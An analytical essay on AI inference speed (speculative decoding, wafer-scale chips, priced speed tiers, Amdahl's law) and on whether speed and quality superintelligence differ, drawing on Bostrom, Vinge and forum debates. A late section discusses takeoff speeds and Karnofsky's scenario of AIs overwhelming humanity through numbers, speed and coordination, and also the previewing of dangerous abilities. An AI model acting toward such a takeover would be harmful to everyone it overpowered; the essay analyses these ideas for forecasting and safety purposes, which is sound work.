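A model has to write tokens one at a time, but it can check several at once. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small draft model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. Done properly, this doesn't lower the quality of the text, because the large model still accepts or generates every token.

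If the draft model guesses k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, the average yield is

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each one, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions triple speed for a fixed number of users, which would raise the 124 tokens per second to about 370. The rack's total output rises only 1.6- to 2-fold, since guessing doesn't help with reading prompts. Checking the guesses also takes extra arithmetic, so the method stops raising output once arithmetic is the bottleneck.

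The speedup depends on how predictable the text is. A draft model can easily finish a familiar phrase or repeat an equation with one term changed. Its predictions will be wrong more often when the large model writes something unexpected, so difficult reasoning may speed up less than routine reasoning.

### Chips the size of a wafer

Chip makers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips. Cerebras makes one chip from the whole wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of memory spread among 900,000 small processors, so the weights sit beside the circuits that use them. The memory's combined bandwidth is 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times that of a GB200.

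At that rate, fetching 50 GB would take 2.4 microseconds, which would limit speed to around 420,000 tokens per second. Cerebras reports up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1.3 milliseconds per token, so memory is evidently no longer the main limit. Most of the time must go into moving results around and into the calculations in each layer, which still have to run one after another.

The drawback is limited capacity, since Kimi K2.6's 500 GB would fill at least 12 wafers. Cerebras puts a few of the model's layers on each wafer and passes each token's intermediate results from one wafer to the next. A single chain therefore uses only one wafer at a time, and the others sit idle unless they are processing other customers' requests.

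The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras at 981 tokens per second, according to Digital Today. That was 6.7 times as fast as the fastest provider using GPUs, the usual chips for AI, and 23 times the median. With a 10,000-token prompt, a 500-token answer took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on the official Kimi service.

The figures for newer equipment come from its maker, Cerebras. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, the company promises that its CS-4 system, which sends data between wafers in two microseconds, will generate more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes a set-up in which GPUs process the prompts and wafers generate the answers. On a mid-sized open model, it produced five times as many tokens per megawatt without slowing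 down any reasoning chain.

GPUs have become faster too. According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed. Astra usually generates 47 tokens per second, so the maximum would be 376, about half the top speed of Sol on wafers. Some of the extra speed came from OpenAI using its own models to improve the software that runs on the chips.

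### The same model at different speeds

Developers now sell the same model at several speeds, creating a natural experiment in which only speed varies.

Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. Willison noted that it offered 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic didn't explain how it worked. Goedecke guessed in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that it used smaller batches, and one of his readers suggested more aggressive speculative decoding. Either method would use more hardware per token.

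In August, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a tier of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs at up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras says it has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard version. The table adds later tiers, using the maximum speeds reported by their developers.

| Tier | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | 2.5× | 6× |
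| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | 2.5× | 2× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | 2.5× | 2× |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 8× | 6× |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | 2.5× | 2× |

*Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* reports that the premium for 2.5 times the speed fell from sixfold to twofold within months for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* reports the same drop for Sol. The first price was therefore probably well above the cost of the extra hardware, unless the methods improved very quickly. OpenAI also takes 30% off the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra for eligible background jobs that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for those that can wait up to eight.

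Prices may not keep falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. Small batches are expensive to run when hardware is scarce.

### When speed comes from a weaker model

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark five days after Anthropic's first fast mode. It ran on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second, but it was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, Spark quickly drew an orange duck merged with the bicycle. The full model took much longer and drew a far better pelican.

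Goedecke found that Spark got confused and misused its tools in ways the full model didn't. He argues that a sixfold speedup isn't worth 20% more mistakes, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes. Suppose a task takes two minutes of waiting and an average of ten minutes of fixing mistakes. The faster model would cut the waiting to 20 seconds but raise the fixing to 12 minutes, so the user would finish 20 seconds later.

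Spark differed from the full model in both speed and ability, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of speed. Comparisons across the market have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model in July 2026, at 939 tokens per second, and Claude Opus 5 as the most capable. None of the four fastest models was among the four most capable.

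Small models can run much faster still. Willison describes a chip that the Canadian start-up Taalas built specifically to run Llama 3.1 8B, which generates 17,000 tokens per second. That model, from 2024, would fail most of the problems discussed so far at any speed.

### The price of an hour saved

The tiers put a price on waiting. If a model writes v tokens per second at p dollars per token, and a faster tier multiplies the speed by s and the price by m, then

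price per hour saved = 3,600 × v × p × (m − 1) ÷ (1 − 1/s)

The result is $49 for Opus 4.6's fast mode, using Goedecke's estimate of 65 tokens per second at standard speed, and $48 for GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast.

GPT-6 Astra also has a fast mode at twice the standard price. If it runs at 2.5 times the standard speed, each hour saved costs only $14. Switching from fast to Ultrafast then saves less time for more money. On a 40,000-token chain, it cuts the wait from 5.7 minutes to 1.8 and raises the cost from $4 to $12, or $123 per hour saved. That is about what Ord's software engineer earns, so Ultrafast might just be worth it for an engineer who would otherwise sit and wait, but probably not for one who can do something else in the meantime.

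These figures are based on the faster tiers always running at top speed. They also leave out input tokens, which also carry the premium, so an agent that keeps rereading long files would cost more per hour saved.

### Amdahl's law

Faster generation shortens only the part of a task that consists of generating tokens. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, gives the effect on the whole. If tokens take up a fraction f of the time and become s times faster, then

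overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

When token generation takes 60% of a task's time, generating tokens ten times faster makes the whole task only about 2.2 times faster. Instant generation would make it 2.5 times faster.

Alderson, a software developer who blogs about AI, gives rough numbers for one turn of a coding agent. At 50 tokens per second, the model writes for 40 seconds, its tools run for 15 and the user reviews the result for 10. At 250 tokens per second, the writing takes 8 seconds but the rest still takes 25, so making the model five times faster makes the turn only about twice as fast. Reading a long prompt can also take time, and according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers, the mode speeds up output but does not shorten the delay before the first token.

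Cerebras reports that Sol Ultrafast finished a sample of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster than standard Sol. If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that token generation took 88% of standard Sol's time. If the increase in token speed was smaller, that share was higher. At 88%, tools and other delays account for about two thirds of Ultrafast's time, and no further increase in token speed could make the tasks more than 8.7 times faster than on standard Sol.

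In the same company's other test, reported in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), Sol Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. This result is harder to interpret because the two models ran in different agent programs, and one may have written more than the other.

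Token generation can take up a much smaller share of the time spent debugging. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to track down a fault in a graphics driver. The fix changed a single line, but finding it took 24 patches that added debugging information and 18 restarts.

Nobody reported how long each part took, so these times are guesses. If each of the 18 restarts and tests took five minutes, together they took an hour and a half. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens for each patch, the writing took 33 minutes at 60 tokens per second and would take less than three at 750, which would make the whole job only 1.3 times faster. The AI also concluded several times that the fault was impossible to solve, which a faster model would have done sooner, and Torvalds had to keep the search going.

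### More thinking before a deadline

A customer who has a fixed amount of time can use the extra speed for a better answer instead of an earlier one:

thinking budget = generation speed × (deadline − time spent on everything else)

Suppose GPT-6 Astra has ten minutes for a problem that needs no tools. These are the options:

| Method | Total tokens | Longest chain | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
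| One chain at standard speed | 28,200 | 28,200 | $1.41 |
| One chain at Ultrafast speed | 225,600 | 225,600 | $68 |
| Eight parallel chains at standard speed | 225,600 | 28,200 | $11 |

The Ultrafast chain has eight times as many tokens as the standard one, which is three doublings. At five points per doubling, that would add 15 points of accuracy if the problem lies on the rising part of the logarithmic curve. The chain also costs 48 times as much, because each token is six times the price.

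Eight parallel chains generate as many tokens as one Ultrafast chain by the same deadline, for a sixth of the price. Paying more for Ultrafast therefore makes sense only if later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, or if nobody can tell which of the eight answers is right. A customer without a deadline could instead run the long chain at standard speed, which takes 80 minutes and costs $11.

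Amdahl's law limits the gain less here. If tools take four of the ten minutes, both versions have six minutes left for thinking, and the faster one still gets eight times as many tokens. The gain shrinks when extra thinking leads to extra tool use. In Alderson's example, an agent can complete about 55 turns in an hour at 50 tokens per second and about 109 at 250, so if it has to test every idea, five times the speed allows only about twice as many tests.

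Cerebras' tests of Sol held the work roughly constant and measured the time saved. In the GDPval comparison, both versions ran at medium reasoning effort. The tests therefore show that speed can shorten a task without making the result worse. The case that speed also improves answers under a deadline still depends on combining these speeds with accuracy curves from other experiments. A direct test would give the same model the same ten minutes at both speeds, let it think for the whole time and compare the scores. Nvidia's live olympiad run comes closer to this, but it has no matching run with the slower, more accurate model.

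### Who pays for speed

Most of the uses that developers advertise rely on the extra speed to deliver answers sooner. OpenAI suggests Ultrafast for voice customer support, helping shoppers before they lose interest and checking suspicious transactions. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, an early customer, says it lets developers work alongside the models "in a more focused and productive way". Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, told Cerebras that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can turn to something else.

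Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool Claude Code recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that run unattended. For simple tasks, it suggests combining fast mode with a lower effort setting, which saves more time but reduces the model's thinking.

Faster generation can also improve quality less directly. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs and choose the next check, so they can test more explanations before the outage does much damage. Its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. Each answer may be no better than before, but each round can build on the results of earlier ones. This works only if the experiments are short or consist mostly of calls to the model, because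 Ultrafast won't shorten a six-hour training run.

All of these accounts come from companies that sell speed or from customers they chose to quote. Alderson, who has no such commercial stake, says he hasn't come across anyone who uses the fast tiers daily, because they cost too much. He does choose his models by speed, though. He found Claude Fable so slow that he went back to an older Opus model, which was good enough for most of his work. He expects mathematics research to be an exception, since it can use huge amounts of reasoning.

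OpenAI had previewed Ultrafast weeks before its agents' run on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the agents averaged only about 41 tokens per second each, slightly less than a customer gets from GPT-6 Astra at the standard rate. The average includes time the agents spent waiting for tools and messages, so they probably wrote faster than that when they weren't waiting.

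## Does reasoning time erase the line between speed and quality?

If a faster chip lets a model think longer before a deadline, and longer thinking leads to better answers, then a faster chip in effect makes the model smarter. Cerebras (2025) drew this conclusion about its own products, writing that in today's best models "higher speed directly translates to higher intelligence". If so, two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are really one. The full argument has four steps:

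1. A system has superhuman quality if it can answer questions that humans can't answer in practice.
2. Longer reasoning produces such answers.
3. A system gets longer reasoning by being faster.
4. Quality is therefore speed that the system has spent.

In an endnote to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the distinction between speed and quality "blurred" for AI systems that don't imitate the brain. His simplest example of a fast mind is an emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but it would have the same talents as the person it copied. A reasoning model can use extra steps to improve its answers, so its speed and quality are harder to tell apart.

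Steps 1 to 3 of the argument hold for many problems. The conclusion doesn't follow from them, mainly because the value of an extra reasoning step depends on how well the system already reasons.

### What Bostrom meant by quality

Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, ants live in large, organised societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. Yet none of these animals has complex language or makes elaborate long-term plans. Bostrom concludes that human achievements depend largely on specific features of the human brain. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune although their minds otherwise work normally. Their general intelligence doesn't make up for the missing ability.

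Bostrom attributes quality to how a mind is built. Step 1 instead defines it by results, which can have other causes. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents, so the proof alone doesn't show how well any one agent was thinking.

Bostrom also separates what a superintelligence can do itself, its direct reach, from what it could do after building other minds, its indirect reach. Any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. Humans also have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build a superintelligence of any form.

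Their direct reach differs. A fast mind is best at long series of dependent steps, and a collective is best at work that divides into parts. A mind of higher quality could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond both. Bostrom expects such problems to have many interdependent parts and no way to check a partial solution. He is more confident that a loose collective would fail at them, and says a fast mind could perhaps solve some. *Superintelligence 5* also ranks a fast mind above a group, on the grounds that it can try the group's different approaches in turn.

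A fast system that spends a year designing a better thinker has used its speed to produce quality, but only indirectly, through the thinker it designed. Speed and quality are still different properties, even when a system can use one to get the other.

### A person with unlimited paper

A stronger case for step 4 comes from the theory of computation. Bostrom notes that an ordinary person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out the steps of a Turing machine, and so compute anything a superintelligence could. He replies that practical limits matter, since a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to run a Turing machine but presumably couldn't win a Fields medal in mathematics.

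Members of an online reading group on the book questioned the distinction between speed and quality. If the person would eventually reach the same answer, a mind of higher quality seems to be just a much faster one. One answer was that the two kinds of improvement look different as they happen, because greater speed shortens every task by the same proportion, while a better method shortens some tasks abruptly and barely affects others.

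Suppose a computer does a million operations per second and has to process n items. The old method takes n² operations and the new one takes n × log₂ n.

| Items | Old method | Old method, computer 10 times faster | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.00001 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 1.2 days | 20 seconds |

The faster computer gives a tenfold gain in both rows. The new method gives a threefold gain in the first row and a 50,000-fold gain in the second.

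Other members doubted that speed and quality could be separated so clearly. A system that searches possible designs ten times faster may find better ones, and an observer who saw only the designs would credit it with better thinking. Repeating an experiment more times can also make up for a cruder experimental design.

The most important objection was that the person with the scrap paper needs a procedure to follow, and finding the right one is itself a hard intellectual task. A monkey with an unlimited computer may know that it wants bananas, but it doesn't know what to compute to get them. The Turing machine argument assumes that someone has already found the procedure. The theorems about chains of thought have the same gap, because they show that some transformer could carry out a long procedure but not that a given model will find it.

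### A dog at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity". To show why a stronger kind would be different, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. He thought rewiring the dog's mind first might change the answer.

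In a mailing-list message titled *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) described a way to get genius out of poodles. Trainers teach twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, which is enough to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine. A computer then runs copies of their brains, and the simulated dogs follow instructions on a virtual tape. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the system uses whichever response most of them give. If each dog erred at random 5% of the time, the majority would fail about once in 90 million steps.

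The poodles would have to work extremely fast to emulate a human brain. One figure in *Superintelligence* is 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. At one operation per second, the poodles would take about 44 trillion years to emulate a single second of human thought, and at a million times that speed they would still take 44 million years. A more efficient program would reduce the time, but the poodles wouldn't be able to write it.

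Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that speed increases how many problems a mind can solve in a given time but not the quality of its solutions, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. He also argued that the intelligence in Bostrom's kennel would belong to the larger system and not to the dogs, just as human intelligence doesn't belong to single neurons.

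Early language models allow a real version of this test. In a discussion of reasoning models, one forum user claimed that no amount of inference compute could make GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, solve AIME math problems. Another replied that nobody had trained GPT-2 to use a chain of thought. Both can be right, because training might produce a capable model of the same size, but that model would have different weights and a different way of thinking, much like Vinge's rewired dog.

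### A thousand years on one theorem

A person of average ability is a harder case than a dog, because people can learn mathematics. Hal Finney, quoted by Hara Ra (1997) in the same mailing-list discussion, argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. In an interview with Wired, Vinge said that humans don't have enough depth to take advantage of 10,000 years. Bostrom adds that emulations that live that long might go mad or fall into a rut, and that once their memory was full, they would have to forget something for each new thing they learned.

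Participants in the discussion of *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong post about reasoning models, debated whether more thinking time can make up for lower ability. One argued that if a capable person needs a month to solve a problem and a less capable person has failed after 20 years, another 20 years probably won't help. A critic called this a straw man, arguing that returns to thinking are logarithmic and 40 years is only one doubling of 20.

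Suppose a person has a 10% chance of proving a theorem within 20 years, and each doubling of the time adds five percentage points. The chance is 15% after 40 years and about 38% after 1,000. But if raising the chance requires an idea that the person will never have, it is still 10% after 1,000 years. The critic's point about doublings is correct, but it doesn't show that the chance keeps rising with more time.

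Another reply was that human experience can't settle this, but that was based on too narrow a range of working time. The assumption was that a two-hour session and a whole career spent on one problem differ by less than a factor of 1,000. A 40-year career has about 80,000 working hours, 40,000 times as many as the session. The evidence is still thin, though, because few people spend a career on one problem, and those who do are unusually able.

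The comparison may also make language models look better than they are. A person with a thousand years could study, practise and become a better mathematician, but a model's weights don't change while it writes its chain of thought. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the limits of only adding computation at the time of use, because by default nothing the model works out improves it for the next question. It can write notes to itself, but the same model has to use them.

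### A search that doubles with each element

Suppose a puzzle has n switches and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Each extra switch doubles the work, so the largest puzzle a system can finish is

n = log₂(combinations per second × seconds)

At a billion combinations per second, these are the largest puzzles it can finish in an hour:

| System | Work for n switches | Largest puzzle |
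|---|---|---|
| Original | 2ⁿ | 41 switches |
| 1,000 times faster | 2ⁿ | 51 switches |
| 1 million times faster | 2ⁿ | 61 switches |
| Original speed, better method | 2^(n/2) | 83 switches |
| Original speed, much better method | n³ | 15,326 switches |

A millionfold increase in speed lets a solver handle 20 more switches, while a method that halves the exponent lets it handle a puzzle twice as large. The writer Gwern made a similar point about chess in early 2025. Computers have long been able to examine more positions per second than a grandmaster does, but they have to examine the right ones. If search alone worked well enough, he wrote, chess would have been solved in the 1960s.

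This is the clearest counterexample to step 4, but it might not hold if the model spends half its hour looking for a better method and the other half using it. The model's speed would then have led to an improvement that no amount of plain searching could match. There may be no better method, though, or the model may be unable to think of it.

### What longer reasoning buys

Much of the evidence for step 2 is the pattern described earlier, in which accuracy often rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens written, then levels off or falls. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* gives the common lesson of this research as "longer reasoning is not itself the source of improvement". The gains come from what a model does with the extra steps, such as trying different approaches, comparing them and choosing well.

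Some of the gain from reasoning time may come from knowledge the model already has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two studies. One found features inside a model that are associated with reasoning and become active before the model writes the corresponding words. The other, from Google, found that writing a chain of thought can give a model access to stored knowledge that it practically can't reach otherwise. In such cases, the extra time helps a model retrieve what it learned in training, but running a model faster wouldn't supply a fact that its training left out.

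Extra thinking also helps more with some kinds of work than others. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, treats each model at each thinking level as a separate exam candidate and places them all on one scale of ability. These are the average gains from moving up a level:

| Main skill | Low to medium | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
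| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Working within constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |

In the simplest statistical model behind such scales, a gain of 0.26 raises a 50% chance of success to about 56%, and a gain of 0.12 raises it to 53%. Spatial tasks benefit most from the first increase and then much less, while logical reasoning keeps improving at nearly the same rate. World knowledge also gains only 0.12 to 0.13 from the second.

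Step 3 leaves out waiting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that generation speed has become extremely important, because a faster system can do more reasoning in the same time. This is true under a deadline. Without one, a slower chip can run the same model through the same chain, and the answer will be just as good when it arrives. Over the rising part of the curve, the relation is roughly

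accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(generation speed × thinking time)

Doubling either the speed or the time adds b points. The other two numbers depend on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a larger model may use extra thinking more effectively, because it produces better candidate answers and intermediate results, and judges its own work more accurately.

Suppose each doubling of reasoning steps adds five points to the scores of both an old model and a new one, and better training has raised the new model's baseline score by 25 points. The old model needs five more doublings to catch up, or 32 times as many steps. If the baseline has risen by 50 points, it needs 1,024 times as many. If the old model's score stops rising before then, it never catches up. GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that training can produce this kind of gain without a longer chain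 of reasoning.

Not every extra token improves quality, either, because some tasks require a long output. Redwood Research points out that a model can't complete a software project without writing at least a concise version of the code, but could in principle answer a math problem with a single number.

### Which form comes first

The trade-off between speed and quality has also shaped predictions about the first very powerful AI systems. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, responded to a scenario by Holden Karnofsky in which AIs no smarter than people overwhelm humanity through numbers, speed and coordination. Karnofsky assumed that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

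The post used o3-preview's high price on ARC-AGI to estimate that leading models would cost about 1,000 times more to run than people had expected, which would reduce 300 million copies to 300,000. It therefore described speed and collective superintelligence as less concerning than before, and quality superintelligence as slightly more concerning, at least for the first generation of human-level systems.

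Gwern replied that the post had overlooked the main use of such a model, which is to produce training data for the next one. He argued that search raises a score immediately but soon stops helping, so developers need a smarter model to direct it. Distillation then makes the smarter model cheaper to run. On this account, developers accept slower answers at first to improve quality, then regain the speed through distillation.

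Prices since then support Gwern's view about existing abilities. If prices fall thirteenfold a year, the average rate, a thousandfold cost disadvantage disappears in about 2.7 years.

The post may still be right about the newest abilities. Few organisations could afford to spend millions of dollars on one problem, as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes. But that money paid for thousands of agents working together, so the expense limited who could run a large collective without ruling one out.

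According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, the outcome depends on where companies use the computation. If they use it mainly to answer customers, the best answers stay expensive. If they use it during training, outsiders may know less about the strongest models, and repeated distillation may bring transformative AI sooner.

*COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* argues instead that scaling up reasoning would slow takeoff, the period in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it. A slow takeoff lasts months or years instead of hours or days. If extra thinking can stand in for extra training, a developer can preview the next model's abilities by giving the current one 100 times more inference compute. Dangerous abilities would then be expensive to use when they first appeared, and they would appear in a model whose behaviour the developer already knows.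 The proposal depends on tasks in which checking an answer is easier than finding it.

By Forethought's exchange rate, previewing a model with 100 times more pre-training would take roughly 720 times more thinking, rather than 100. Participants also objected that benchmark scores are an imprecise measure of dangerous abilities. One noted that if progress is logarithmic, a design that uses computation 100 times more efficiently would be a very large jump that couldn't be predicted from the old model's curve. Several said "smooth" would describe the idea better than "slow", since an extra way to improve models could bring powerful AI sooner.

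### The case for serial speed

In the same discussion, the participant who raised the 20-year example also argued that models have plenty of speed to spare. He put a large model at 100 tokens per second around the clock and a person at one token per second for eight hours a day, which makes the model 300 times faster. A problem that takes an expert one month would then take the model:

| Steps compared with the expert | Elapsed time |
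|---|---|
| The same number | 2.4 hours |
| 10 times as many | 1 day |
| 300 times as many | 1 month |
| 10,000 times as many | 2.7 years |

If reasoning chains more than 300 times as long as an expert's rarely solve additional problems, a model that can solve a problem at all will usually solve it sooner than a person. On this view, speed remains decisive once models can do research, because each result arrives earlier and the next can build on it, whereas adding researchers in parallel soon brings diminishing returns.

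The estimate of human speed is little more than a guess, because nobody knows how many tokens equals a minute of expert thought. Critics of the broader view point to chess programs, whose playing strength rises only with the logarithm of their thinking time. Research also involves experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. These are reasons to value speed less, but not to expect a slower system to do better.

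### Equal time and equal steps

Two comparisons can show which kind of advantage a system has. In an equal-time test, both systems get the same number of minutes. In an equal-steps test, both get the same number of tokens in a single chain, however long that takes.

| Equal time | Equal steps | System A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | Tie | Speed |
| A wins | A wins | Quality, possibly with speed as well |
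| Tie | A wins | Quality, offset by slower writing |

The simplest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the same model at standard and Ultrafast speed. Its answers should be equally good at both speeds when it takes the same number of steps, so Ultrafast can do better only when time is limited.

In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more problems than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and used about an eighth as many tokens, so longer reasoning can't explain its lead.

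Extending Flash's reasoning chains until it catches up with Opus would test step 4 directly. Flash was 18 points behind, so at five points per doubling of tokens, it would need about 13 times as many, or 530,000 per problem. If it then matched Opus, a fast enough Flash could replace Opus on this set, but no increase in speed would be enough if its score levelled off first. Nobody has run that test, but neither revision nor three attempts with a judge closed the gap.

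Tokens are an imperfect unit because models differ in how much calculation they do per token. A fair test would therefore also report how many layers the calculation passes through in sequence, and keep the number of parallel attempts equal. Only the equal-time test is practical for comparing models with people.

### Fast on easy questions, slow on hard ones

A model can balance speed and quality differently for each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes adaptive inference, in which a system uses little computation on easy questions and reasons longer about hard ones. It should continue only while the expected improvement justifies the extra time and computation.

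Suppose a right answer is worth $20 and another 10,000 tokens cost 40 cents. The model should continue if those tokens would raise its chance of success by five percentage points, which is worth $1, but stop if they would add only one point, which is worth 20 cents. A model that estimates its chances poorly will waste tokens on easy questions or stop too soon on hard ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reinforcement learning teaches models how long to think as well as what to think.

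The same model can be much faster than a person on one question and slower on another. At 60 tokens per second, it answers a simple question in 300 tokens, or five seconds, where a person might need a minute. A research problem that requires 50 million tokens of sequential reasoning would take it nearly ten days, while an expert who happens to see the solution might finish in a week. Bostrom's definition requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a human mind. A model that uses up its speed advantage on long reasoning for the hardest problems could meet that condition on the simple question and fail it on the research problem.
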